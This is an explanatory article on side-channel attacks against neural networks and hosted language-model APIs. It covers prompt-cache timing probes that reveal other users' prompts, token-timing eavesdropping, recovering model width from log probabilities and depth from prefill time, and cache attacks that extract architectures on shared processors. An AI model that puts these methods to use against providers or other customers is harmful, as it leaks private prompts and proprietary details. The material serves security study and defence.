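# Timing and other side-channel attacks on neural networks and cloud machine-learning APIs

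## How a hosted model answers a request and who can time it

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its duration or power consumption, that carries information its designers did not mean to reveal. A timing attack infers a secret from how long something takes. Researchers developed the first timing attacks against encryption software in the 1990s, and have since used them against machine-learning models that run on a company's servers and answer requests over the internet. The company that runs such a model and sells access is the provider, and a person or organisation with an account is a customer. Depending on the attack, the secret is the model's internal design, text that another customer sent, or the subject of an encrypted conversation.

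The simplest example is a login program that compares the typed password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the wrong first letter fails after one comparison, while a guess with the right first letter and the wrong second fails after two, which takes very slightly longer. An attacker who can measure that difference tries every possible first letter, keeps the one that took longest to fail, and moves on to the second. A password of eight lower-case letters then takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, without timing information. The usual fix is to compare all the characters even after finding a mismatch.

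In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher applied the same idea to secret keys in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. The systems he studied raise a number to a secret power, and the simplest program for this performs an extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of the exponent. An attacker who knows the input numbers can work out which of them would make the multiplication for a given bit slow, and check whether the total times are longer for those inputs. If they are, the bit is probably 1, and the attacker moves on to the next bit. On a 120 MHz Pentium one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12, yet with 250 timings Kocher's test distinguished the right guess from a wrong one in 88 per cent of trials. Brumley and Boneh (2003) showed in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* that timing attacks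 also work against web servers. People had generally thought of them as a danger to smartcards and assumed that a busy server's other work would drown out the signal. Across a campus network, with three routers between their machine and the target, Brumley and Boneh extracted the 1024-bit private key of a server running the OpenSSL encryption library, using about a million queries over about two hours.

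### From prompt to reply

A request to a hosted language model starts as a text prompt, which usually contains standing instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation as well as the latest question. Software on the server splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model processes and produces, which are often words or parts of words. The request then waits until a processor has capacity for it.

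At each step of answering a request, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, from memory. One fetch can serve many requests, so providers save money by processing different customers' requests together, which is called batching. As a result, how long one customer's request waits depends on other customers' traffic.

The model then begins prefill, processing the whole prompt before producing its first output token. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Prefill time depends mainly on the length of the prompt. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured the wait for the first token using vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with a model of 7.6 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100 processor. With nothing to reuse from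 earlier requests, the median wait was 25 milliseconds for a short prompt, 92 milliseconds when 2,048 tokens of shared text were added before each prompt, and 345 milliseconds when 8,192 were added.

The server keeps the keys and values of all the earlier text in memory, in the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to recompute them for every new token. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) notes that the total computation would then grow with the square of the text's length.

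The remaining output tokens come from decode, the stage in which the model produces its answer, ordinarily one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. A decode step has little arithmetic to do for any single request. Most of its time goes on reading the weights and the growing KV cache, so its pace depends on the speed of the memory, on how many requests share the batch and on how long the text has become. (Speculative decoding, a speed-up in which several future tokens are guessed cheaply and the main model checks them together, makes the pace depend on the wording as well.)

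Most services do not hold the answer back until it is complete. They stream it, sending tokens out as the model produces them, so that the customer can start reading. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this. Streaming turns one measurable duration into a long series of them. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token, and after it comes a gap before each further token. For an answer of N tokens,

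total time = time to first token + gap₂ + gap₃ + … + gap_N.

The first term mostly reflects queueing and prefill, while the others mostly reflect decode. *Crossflow* (2026), a paper on scheduling prefill and decode, divides the first term into the delay before the server admits the request, the wait in the prefill queue, prefill itself, and, if a different machine handles decode, the transfer of the KV cache to that machine. An outside observer sees only the sum of these delays.

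The queue can easily account for most of the uncertainty. Shewale and colleagues fixed the shared opening at 4,096 tokens and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 32, and the median time to first token rose from 42 to 759 milliseconds. At the highest load, requests waited an average of 154 milliseconds in the scheduler's queue, and prefill took eleven times as long.

### Reusing the opening of an earlier prompt

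Many prompts begin with the same text. For example, a company that builds a help desk on a hosted model sends the same pages of instructions before every question. Prompt caching avoids recomputing the keys and values for this shared text by reusing the KV cache from an earlier request that began the same way. When the opening is already in the cache, called a cache hit, the model processes only the text that follows. Otherwise the request is a cache miss, and the model has to compute the opening as well.

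These two prompts share an opening:

- "You are the assistant of Harbour Clinic. Answer in one sentence. When do you open?"
- "You are the assistant of Harbour Clinic. Answer in one sentence. Do you treat children?"

The second can reuse everything up to the word "Do". The next two do not share one, although they differ in a single word:

- "Monday. You are the assistant of Harbour Clinic. Answer in one sentence. When do you open?"
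- "Tuesday. You are the assistant of Harbour Clinic. Answer in one sentence. When do you open?"

Stored keys and values can be reused only for a stretch of text that is identical from the very first token. As Yan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Mirage*, each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so those stored for "Clinic" after "Monday" can't be reused for "Clinic" after "Tuesday". Providers enforce this by hashing the text. Anthropic's current documentation, *Prompt caching*, describes a hash that covers everything up to a marked point, so any earlier change produces a different hash and a cache miss. It warns customers against putting the mark on a block that contains a timestamp, since they would then pay to store a new entry with every request and never use one.

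(Real prompts have to be longer than these. OpenAI caches nothing under 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models, and Anthropic sets minimums between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model. The default lifetime of an entry is at least 30 minutes at OpenAI and 5 minutes at Anthropic, where each use renews it.)

The timing difference depends on how much prefill a cache hit saves. Shewale and colleagues found that reuse cut the median time to first token from 92 to 37 milliseconds when prompts shared an opening of 2,048 tokens, and from 345 to 53 milliseconds when they shared 8,192. It made no difference when prompts had no common opening. On a commercial service with a much larger model, the saving can be several seconds. *Prompt caching with Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature from the Claude 3.5 period, reported that caching cut the time from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds for a prompt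 containing a 100,000-token book, and from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt Caching 201*, gives a reduction of up to 80 per cent.

A cache leaks information when it serves users who should not know about each other's prompts. A fast first token then means that someone recently sent a prompt that begins the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both now state that different organisations never share a cache. Operators who run their own servers can get a similar separation with a cache salt, a value mixed into cache keys so that only requests with the same value can share results. Separating caches reduces reuse, so providers had a reason not to do it.

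### Why a remote clock is good enough

Anyone timing a server from a distance measures the network along with the server. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, write the measured response time as

R = t + b + J,

where t is the average time the server spends on the request, b the average time the messages spend travelling, and J the random variation in both, known as jitter. The travelling time is the same whatever the secret is, so it drops out when an attacker compares two kinds of request. The jitter does not, and the attacker has to average it away over many measurements. Kocher had already given the rule of thumb: the number of measurements needed grows roughly as the square of the noise. (He drew from it the lesson that adding random delays is a weak defence, because the attacker can make up for them by measuring more.)

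Network jitter severely limited the classical attacks. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009) could measure events across the internet to within 15 to 100 microseconds after careful filtering. On a connection between two machines in Europe, with about one millisecond of jitter, Van Goethem and colleagues needed 23,220 ordinary requests to reliably detect a timing difference of 10 microseconds, and 333 to detect one of 50 microseconds.

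Carlini and Nasr point out that a language model often takes a fraction of a second to produce one token, whereas a classical timing attack might depend on the much smaller delay that occurs when a value is not in the processor's fastest memory. In the 8,192-token case above, the gap between a hit and a miss is 292 milliseconds, nearly 300 times the jitter on the European connection. If network jitter were the only source of noise, one request would be enough to tell them apart.

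The remaining noise, however, comes from the server, and the jump from 42 to 759 milliseconds under load is more than enough to make a cache hit look like a miss. The size of the timing gap also depends on how much text is being tested. In Shewale and colleagues' measurements, uncached times rise by 253 milliseconds between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, or about 41 microseconds per token. An attacker can therefore easily measure whether a long document is in the cache, but testing whether a single further token matches requires detecting a difference of microseconds on a server whose own delays vary by far more.

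### Three places to stand

What a timing attacker can learn depends first of all on where the attacker is.

The first possible observer is another customer of the same service. Yan and Zhang assume someone with ordinary accounts and no special access, who can send any prompt, repeat it, send many at once, and record when each token of the reply arrives. This person can't see the victim's traffic, but can learn about it from its effect on shared resources such as the cache or the queue. Sometimes the observer doesn't even need to time the reply, because providers charge less for cached tokens and so report the number of them in each response. Keeping a separate cache for each organisation prevents this observer from probing other organisations' requests, but it doesn't protect users of the same application from one another if the application sends all its requests through one account. For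 that case, OpenAI recommends a different cache key for each user to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing", and leaves the application's developer to set the key.

Carlini and Nasr's examples of network eavesdroppers include a malicious internet provider, a compromised router, and a device on the same wireless network as the victim. An eavesdropper can record when each encrypted packet in the victim's conversation passes, how large it is and which service it belongs to, but cannot read or alter it, or ask the victim to send the message again. To compensate, the eavesdropper can collect timings in advance. In their basic experiment, Carlini and Nasr sent each candidate prompt to the model about 100 times, recorded the gaps between tokens, and later looked for the closest match in the victim's traffic. This method works only if the server streams its reply, because an answer sent all at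 once has no gaps to record.

An attacker can also run a program on the same hardware as the victim's. Cloud companies routinely rent out parts of one physical machine to different people, so an attacker may be able to rent space on the victim's machine. Brumley and Boneh carried out their attack between two processes on one computer, and found that it also worked between two virtual machines, which are supposed to be isolated from each other. With no network to add noise, differences of microseconds are much easier to detect. Van Goethem and colleagues needed 23,220 requests to detect a 10-microsecond difference over a network within Europe, but only 20 on the machine itself. The attacker's program can also observe traces that never reach the network, such as which parts of a shared processor's memory cache another program has just used.

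### Membership, reconstruction and advantage

Attacks on a shared cache test for membership or reconstruct text. A membership attack tests whether someone has recently sent a text that the attacker already has, such as a leaked contract or a particular medical questionnaire. The attacker sends the text as a probe, a request that tests whether a given text is in the cache, and times the reply. A reconstruction attack recovers text that the attacker doesn't already have. It works much like the password attack. The attacker starts from a known opening, tries possible continuations, and keeps the one that gets the fastest reply, since a longer match leaves less to compute. (In the password attack, a longer match made the reply slower.) Reconstruction therefore takes a long series of membership tests that must detect very small differences, and it is much harder than a single membership attack.

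Since any single timing can mislead, researchers need a measure of how often the attacker is right. Advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not:

advantage = P("cached" | cached) − P("cached" | not cached).

Suppose an attacker labels a text "cached" whenever the reply takes under 200 milliseconds, and tests this rule on 100 texts that are in the cache and 100 that are not. The attacker labels 90 of the first group "cached" and, because some replies to uncached texts are also quick, 20 of the second. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these two rates, 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Guessing by coin toss gives an advantage of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and so does always answering "cached", with 1 − 1. Only a rule that makes no errors reaches 1. Carlini and Nasr define success for their eavesdropper in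 a closely related way. The victim tosses a coin to decide which kind of message to send, and the eavesdropper must guess the kind with a probability above one half. When both kinds are equally likely, the share of correct guesses is (1 + advantage) / 2, which is 85 per cent in the example.

Outside the laboratory, a candidate text is seldom as likely to be cached as not. If only 10 of 10,000 candidates are cached, the same rule flags 9 of them along with 1,998 of the others, so fewer than one in 200 of the texts it flags is actually cached. Averaging over repeated probes, Kocher's remedy for noise, is also difficult here. The first probe usually puts its text into the cache, so the second one hits whether or not anyone else sent it. The attacker can wait for the entry to expire or push it out with many unrelated requests, but that also removes the victim's entry, and the attacker must then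 wait for the victim to send the text again before taking another useful measurement.

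## Estimating the size of a hidden model from its response time

A model's size stays the same between requests, so an attacker estimating it can repeat a measurement thousands of times without affecting the result, unlike an attacker probing a cache. Three numbers describe the size of a language model. The depth, L, is the number of layers, which run in order. The hidden dimension or width, d, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token between layers. The parameter count, P, is the total number of weights. Providers usually keep all three secret because they largely determine what a model costs to run and how much memory it needs.

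### An early experiment on image classifiers

In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) used run time to help them copy image classifiers. A processor can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, but it has to finish one layer before starting the next, so a deeper network takes longer.

Layers with more weights take longer to run, so run time doesn't depend on depth alone. In a sample of the timings, versions of the 16-layer network VGG16 took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds, and versions of the 19-layer VGG19 took between 0.55 and 1.11 seconds, so a time of 0.7 seconds could come from either. Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks of various depths and layer sizes, then trained several regression models to predict depth from time. The most accurate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean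 squared error was 3.77, so it was typically off by about two layers.

They then attacked three VGG-style networks that sorted the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten classes.

| True depth | Run time (seconds) | Predicted depth | Target's test accuracy | Substitute's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.036 | 8.8 | 88.03% | 86.06% |
| 11 | 0.107 | 10.15 | 89.26% | 85.65% |
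| 13 | 0.186 | 12.8 | 90.19% | 85.30% |

Duddu and colleagues always rounded the prediction up, which gave the right depth in all three cases. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have put the second network at 10 layers.

Knowing the depth narrows the search for a substitute, but still leaves too many designs to try them all. The researchers allowed six designs for each convolutional layer (two filter sizes and three numbers of filters), so a network with eight such layers has 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, variants. They searched these using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A small controller network proposed a design of the estimated depth, the researchers trained that design to imitate the target's answers, and the controller received a reward based on the resulting accuracy. After 50 designs, they kept the best one. All three substitutes came within five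 percentage points of their targets' accuracy.

The substitutes match the targets in accuracy but not in design. The first has 535,114 parameters, while the network it imitates has 309,290. Duddu and colleagues did not run the search without the depth estimate, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed. They also measured times on the machine that ran the neural network, using a clock that excludes time spent on other programs. They discussed an attack over a computer network only as a possible extension.

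### Width from the probabilities of single tokens

Nobody can train 50 candidate copies of a large language model to see which one fits, so a more realistic aim is to estimate the model's dimensions. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack that estimates a model's width (d), depth (L) and parameter count (P) through an API. It first estimates the width from the probabilities that some APIs return along with each token, then uses the width and response times to estimate the depth.

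To choose the next token, a language model turns its final list of d numbers, h, into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z:

z = Wh,

where W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The log probability of token i is zᵢ minus a quantity that is the same for every token, namely log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …).

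A model with width d = 4,096 may have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its logits can't vary freely, because every list of 128,256 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. In a toy model with d = 2, an attacker who has the logits for two suitable prompts can write the logits for any third prompt as a combination of them. In general, the attacker can put the logits for many prompts into a table with one row per prompt. The table's rank, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, can't exceed d. The attacker adds rows until the rank stops growing, and that rank is the width.

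Two groups independently used this limit in 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did so in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did so in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both relied on logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a large enough bias pushes any token into the top five. The attacker then subtracts the known bias and, with enough queries, recovers the logits for the whole vocabulary.

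Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at one or two dollars per model. OpenAI confirmed all three. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800, but withheld them at OpenAI's request. Finlayson and colleagues saw the rank for gpt-3.5-turbo level off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the rank. They noted that most known models of this width have about 7 billion parameters, but that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many alternative blocks of weights (experts) for each token.

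OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Ellis and colleagues therefore assume an API that has no logit bias and returns only the log probability of each token the model produces. An attacker can still send the same prompt repeatedly, with random sampling turned on, and record the log probability of each token that appears. But different prompts produce different sets of tokens, so the resulting table has many gaps. To calculate the rank, the attacker needs more than d tokens that have each appeared at least once under every prompt.

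Ordinary text does not work for this because a few continuations are much more likely than the rest. Ellis and colleagues instead used meaningless strings of five characters, drawn from Latin, Chinese, Arabic, Braille, emoji and other groups. Their search program changed one character at a time and kept the strings whose most likely next token had a low probability. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to 2. The higher temperature reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68 to 14 per cent for one good prompt, but only from 95 to 34 per cent for a poor one.

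Even with ideal prompts, the number of samples is enormous. Suppose the model picked every one of 128,256 tokens with equal probability. The chance that a given token has not come up after N samples is about e^(−N/128,256), and the token has to come up under every one of the 20,000 prompts that Ellis and colleagues used. The expected size of the common set is therefore

128,256 × (1 − e^(−N/128,256))^20,000,

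which reaches 4,096 only when N is about 1.1 million. Ellis and colleagues relaxed the requirement by repeatedly deleting the prompt or token with the most gaps until they had a complete table. On the other hand, real probabilities are uneven, which makes the rare tokens harder to collect. At their largest budget they drew a million samples for each prompt, or 20 billion in all. Someone who wanted to finish that in 30 days would need about 7,700 samples per second.

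The rank is also hard to read from the table. Using log probabilities in place of logits adds at most one to the rank, because it shifts each row by a constant. Rounding is a bigger problem. These models compute with about three decimal digits of precision, and the small errors make every row look slightly independent of the others. Ellis and colleagues therefore calculated the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, and looked for the point where real variation ends and rounding noise begins. The eigenvalues fall by several orders of magnitude at that point with the complete logits that logit bias provides, but decline smoothly with the common set. For the common set, the program therefore has to bracket the bend in the curve, pick the sharpest point within the bracket and round up to a multiple of 128.

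OLMo-3 7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have a true width of 4,096, but only the bracket for OLMo contained it. That bracket ran from 3,585 to 4,730. The bracket for Llama ran from 1,655 to 3,077, so even its upper end was about a quarter too low. Ellis and colleagues attribute the underestimate to too few samples, even at a million per prompt.

### Depth from the time taken to read a long prompt

With an estimate of d, the attacker turns to timing. The attacker sends long prompts and asks for only one token of output, so that prefill accounts for nearly all of the response time. In every layer, the attention mechanism compares the prompt's tokens with one another. A prompt of ℓ tokens has on the order of ℓ² pairs, and the work for each pair is proportional to d. For a model with L layers, Ellis and colleagues write the response time as

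T = βLℓ²d + α.

Here β is the time per unit of work, which depends on the hardware and the serving software, and α is the part of the delay that doesn't depend on prompt length. They estimated both from open models whose L and d they knew. For the target model, the attacker measures T at several prompt lengths and plots it against ℓ². The slope of the line is βLd, so

L = slope / (βd).

The formula leaves out the rest of the work in each layer, which grows in proportion to ℓd², so it is accurate only for prompts long enough for attention to dominate. Ellis and colleagues' rule for estimating that length gives about 16,000 tokens for a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Shewale and colleagues timed shorter prompts and found that quadrupling the shared text raised the wait slightly less than fourfold, whereas quadratic growth would have raised it sixteenfold.

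Ellis and colleagues timed each model with 100 requests at each of 24 prompt lengths, on a server that handled one request at a time. They discarded 12 of the lengths, including those that were too short, and subtracted the time for a one-token prompt, which removes most of the fixed delay.

The last step is to convert width and depth into a parameter count:

P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2r + 3f)d² + (2L + 1)d.

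V is the size of the vocabulary. The first term counts the weights in two tables, one for turning each token into a list of d numbers and the other, the W above, for turning the final list into logits. The second term counts the weights in the layers. Each layer has 2d² weights for attention queries and outputs, 2rd² for keys and values, and 3fd² for the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention. The ratio r is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads (models often share keys and values between several heads to save memory), and f is the width of the feed-forward block divided by d. The third term counts a few scaling weights and is negligible.

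Take d = 4,096, L = 32, V = 128,256, r = 1/4 and f = 3.5, which are the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B:

- token tables: 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 = 1.051 billion
- layers: 32 × (2 + 0.5 + 10.5) × 4,096² = 32 × 13 × 16.78 million = 6.979 billion
- scaling weights: 65 × 4,096 = 0.0003 billion

The total is 8.03 billion, which is the model's actual parameter count.

If the estimate of d is 20 per cent too low, at 3,277, the estimated number of layers will be 25 per cent too high, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. The slope of the timing line fixes only the product Ld, which is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072, and dividing this by 3,277 gives 40 layers instead of 32. The parameter count comes out at 6.42 billion, which is 20 per cent too low, because the weights in the layers are proportional to Ld² and 1.25 × 0.8² = 0.8. Any percentage error in d therefore produces the same percentage error in P, however precise the timing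 is. Without an estimate of d, timing can't distinguish 32 layers of width 4,096 from 64 layers of width 2,048, although the second model would have only half as many weights in its layers.

### Accuracy on 32 open models

Ellis and colleagues developed the method on seven models and tested it on 32 others from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families. The test models had 135 million to 30 billion parameters, widths of 576 to 4,096, and 16 to 48 layers.

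The estimate of d was off by 23 per cent on average across all 32 models, and by 9 per cent for the mixture-of-experts models. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10 per cent for 12. The worst errors, between 49 and 64 per cent, were on ordinary (dense) models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

If the attacker already has an accurate width d, the average error for depth L and parameter count P is about 53 per cent on models with at least 3 billion parameters. When Ellis and colleagues ran both stages in sequence, on models from 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40 per cent for d, 25 per cent for L and 65 per cent for P. Oddly, the depth error was lower with an estimated width than with the true one. The averages may cover different models, and errors can also cancel, since too small a width raises the depth estimate and would correct a timing estimate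 that was too low. Some individual results were much better. Given the true width, the errors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were about 16 per cent for depth and 14 per cent for parameters, and those for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were about 20 and 18 per cent.

The timing stage fails for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, with errors that often exceed 100 per cent. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the work the formula describes doesn't yet dominate the response time in such small models. The stage also failed, for a related reason, on two Granite models that accept at most 4,096 tokens. By the paper's rule, the larger one would need prompts of more than about 14,600 tokens for attention to dominate.

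The timing stage needs about 10 million tokens. Using more hardly improves the result for the larger models, because most of the error left after extra measurements reduce random noise comes from differences between models that the formula ignores. Finding the width d takes between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At the price of $1.75 per million input tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page, the timing stage would cost $17.50 and finding the width would cost between $175,000 and $1.75 million.

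Ellis and colleagues calculate that they used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack would have needed. The real gap is probably larger, because they assume the logit-bias attacker collects logits for the entire vocabulary, whereas Carlini and colleagues point out that logits for slightly more than d tokens are enough to find the width.

### Applying the method to a commercial API

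Ellis and colleagues conclude that current APIs are not restricted enough to hide a model's architecture. But they tested only open models on hardware they controlled, and an outsider would find a commercial service harder to attack in several ways.

The API may not return log probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer quotes an error message from models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The same developer still got log probabilities from GPT-5.1. According to a post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Without log probabilities, the attacker can't carry out the first stage and learns only the product Ld. Reasoning also complicates the timing, because the model may produce a long hidden text before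 the first token the customer sees. Ellis and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen models that offer it.

Calibration is a more general problem, because the attacker has to know β for the provider's servers, and β depends on the processors, the software, the numerical precision and the number of processors that share the work. If the provider's system is twice as fast as the one on which the attacker measured β, a 32-layer model appears to have 16 layers. Ellis and colleagues transferred their calibration between two Nvidia processors, the H200 and the A100, and the average error stayed at around 50 per cent, but they had to time a whole group of models on both. An outsider could do the same only if the provider also offered several open models on the same kind of system as the secret one.

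A model's design can also make the formula inaccurate. The Qwen 3.5 models fall on a line with a different slope from the others because many of their layers use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to ℓ rather than ℓ². An attacker who applied the usual β to them would underestimate their number of layers. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family first. Other researchers have developed fingerprinting methods for this, but a closed model with a new design belongs to no known family.

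Mixture-of-experts models cause a larger error in the parameter count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936. With these correct values and the paper's default ratios, the formula gives 3.24 billion parameters instead of the actual 30.5 billion. The formula counts one feed-forward block per layer, but this model has 128 experts in each layer. Where they could, Ellis and colleagues took the ratios from a list of known models, which an attacker can't do for a secret model. They acknowledge that they have not tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments.

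Other customers' traffic is less of an obstacle here than in cache attacks. Because the model's size doesn't change, the attacker can spread the requests over days and use only the fastest replies. The attacker can also easily avoid prompt caching by starting every prompt with a different random string.

For the same reasons, a provider can't easily hide the slope. A fixed delay changes only α, and random delays average out. Duddu and colleagues proposed dummy computations, but these would have to grow with the length of the prompt to disguise the depth, which would make the service slower and more expensive for everyone.

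The method is more promising for comparisons. If one provider runs two models of similar design on the same system, β cancels, and the ratio of the two slopes is the ratio of their Ld values. An outsider could also time the same API every week to detect changes in the slope, although a change could come from new hardware or a new model.

### Size from factual recall

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates parameter counts without timing or log probabilities. Li reasons that a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, and has to store it in its weights. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the parameter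 count at which a line fitted to these results reaches that model's score.

When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size and 86 per cent were within a factor of three. The 90 per cent prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the central estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This interval is probably too narrow, because very few of the open models have more than a trillion parameters.

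An earlier version of the paper gave single estimates of model size. Two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC, checked it in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the scoring differed from the paper's description of it and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li, commenting as bojieli, replied that "no single point estimate is honest". In the comment, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 2.6 trillion parameters under one scoring rule and 7.8 trillion under another. The revised paper does not penalize wrong answers and reports intervals.

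Refusals lower the estimates, because a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that doesn't know. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than to a smaller model. The estimates for models that often refuse are therefore lower bounds.

When the estimate is too low, NightVision's average error of 65 per cent is similar to a factor of 3.2, because the model is then 2.9 times as large as the estimate. Li's method is better for large commercial models because it needs only the text of the answers, and Li calibrated it on models up to 50 times the size of the largest that Ellis and colleagues tested. It also suits mixture-of-experts models better. Li found that total parameters predicted their scores better than the parameters in use for each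 token, presumably because the facts are spread across all the experts, including those that are not used for a given answer and so add nothing to its computing time.

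## Reading a model's architecture from shared processors

An API's response time combines the time spent in all of a model's layers. An attacker who can run a program on the same processor as the model can follow the computation and measure each layer separately.

### How programs on one chip observe each other

Reading from main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data and instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache. This hardware cache is unrelated to prompt caching. Each core of a typical server chip has its own small caches, and all the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. The operating system prevents one program from reading another's memory, but the two still compete for space in the shared cache. A program can time its own reads to tell whether the data was already in the cache.

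In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) used two existing techniques to infer the architecture of image classifiers from a shared processor's cache. The first, Flush+Reload, works when attacker and victim share memory, such as a software library that the operating system stores only once. The attacker removes one line of the library's code from the cache, waits, and reads it again. If the read is fast (under 75 processor cycles in their experiment), the victim has run that line in the meantime.

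The second technique, Prime+Probe, needs no shared memory. The attacker fills the part of the cache where the victim's line would go, waits, and measures how long it takes to read the same data back. A read of more than 500 cycles means the victim's line has pushed out some of the attacker's data. Prime+Probe is noisier than Flush+Reload but more realistic in a cloud, because most cloud companies turn off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs.

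### From code traces to layer sizes

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the dimensions of the matrices depend on the design of the layer. For a convolutional layer, Yan and colleagues needed three numbers:

- n, the number of filters
- k, the number of pixels each filter covers, times the number of filters in the layer before
- m, the number of positions in the output image

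If k is 576 and the previous layer has 64 filters, each filter covers 576 / 64 = 9 pixels, so it is 3 pixels wide and 3 high.

Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so software libraries cut them into blocks and multiply those one at a time. The block sizes are public in OpenBLAS, which is open source. On the researchers' machine, a full block covered 512 rows of the first matrix. OpenBLAS copies each block into a buffer before using it, using a different function for each matrix. The attacker checks one line of code in each function every 2,000 cycles to count the calls.

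The count gives the number of blocks, b. When the matrix doesn't divide into whole blocks, OpenBLAS adds the remainder to the last full block and splits the total into two equal, smaller blocks. The attacker therefore also compares the time for the last block with the time for a full one:

m = (b − 2) × 512 + 2 × (t_last / t_full) × 512.

If there are three blocks and the last takes three-quarters as long as a full one, m is 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 1,280. The attacker finds n and k from the same trace in a similar way. A shortcut connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one's. This addition takes time, so the attacker can detect a shortcut from an unusually long pause between two multiplications.

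When m or k is no more than twice the block size, the attacker learns only a range of possible values. For one layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the true m was 784 and the measured range was 524 to 1,536. Yan and colleagues narrowed such ranges by requiring neighbouring layers to have compatible dimensions, for example by allowing only whole-number filter widths.

They then counted how many designs remained possible. They ran the attack on OpenBLAS and on MKL, Intel's closed-source library, whose block sizes they worked out by experiment.

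| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting figures are for an attacker who already knows the number and type of layers, and they count only distinct layers. VGG-16 has five of these, each with 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter widths, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, combinations. The number in the last row is very large because MKL multiplies small matrices with a different routine, which Prime+Probe could not track.

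Even with a short list of designs, the attacker has to train the candidates and compare them, as in Duddu and colleagues' search, because the attack doesn't reveal the weights. Yan and colleagues assumed that training each candidate would take two days on one rented graphics processor at $3 an hour. At that rate, training costs about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144.

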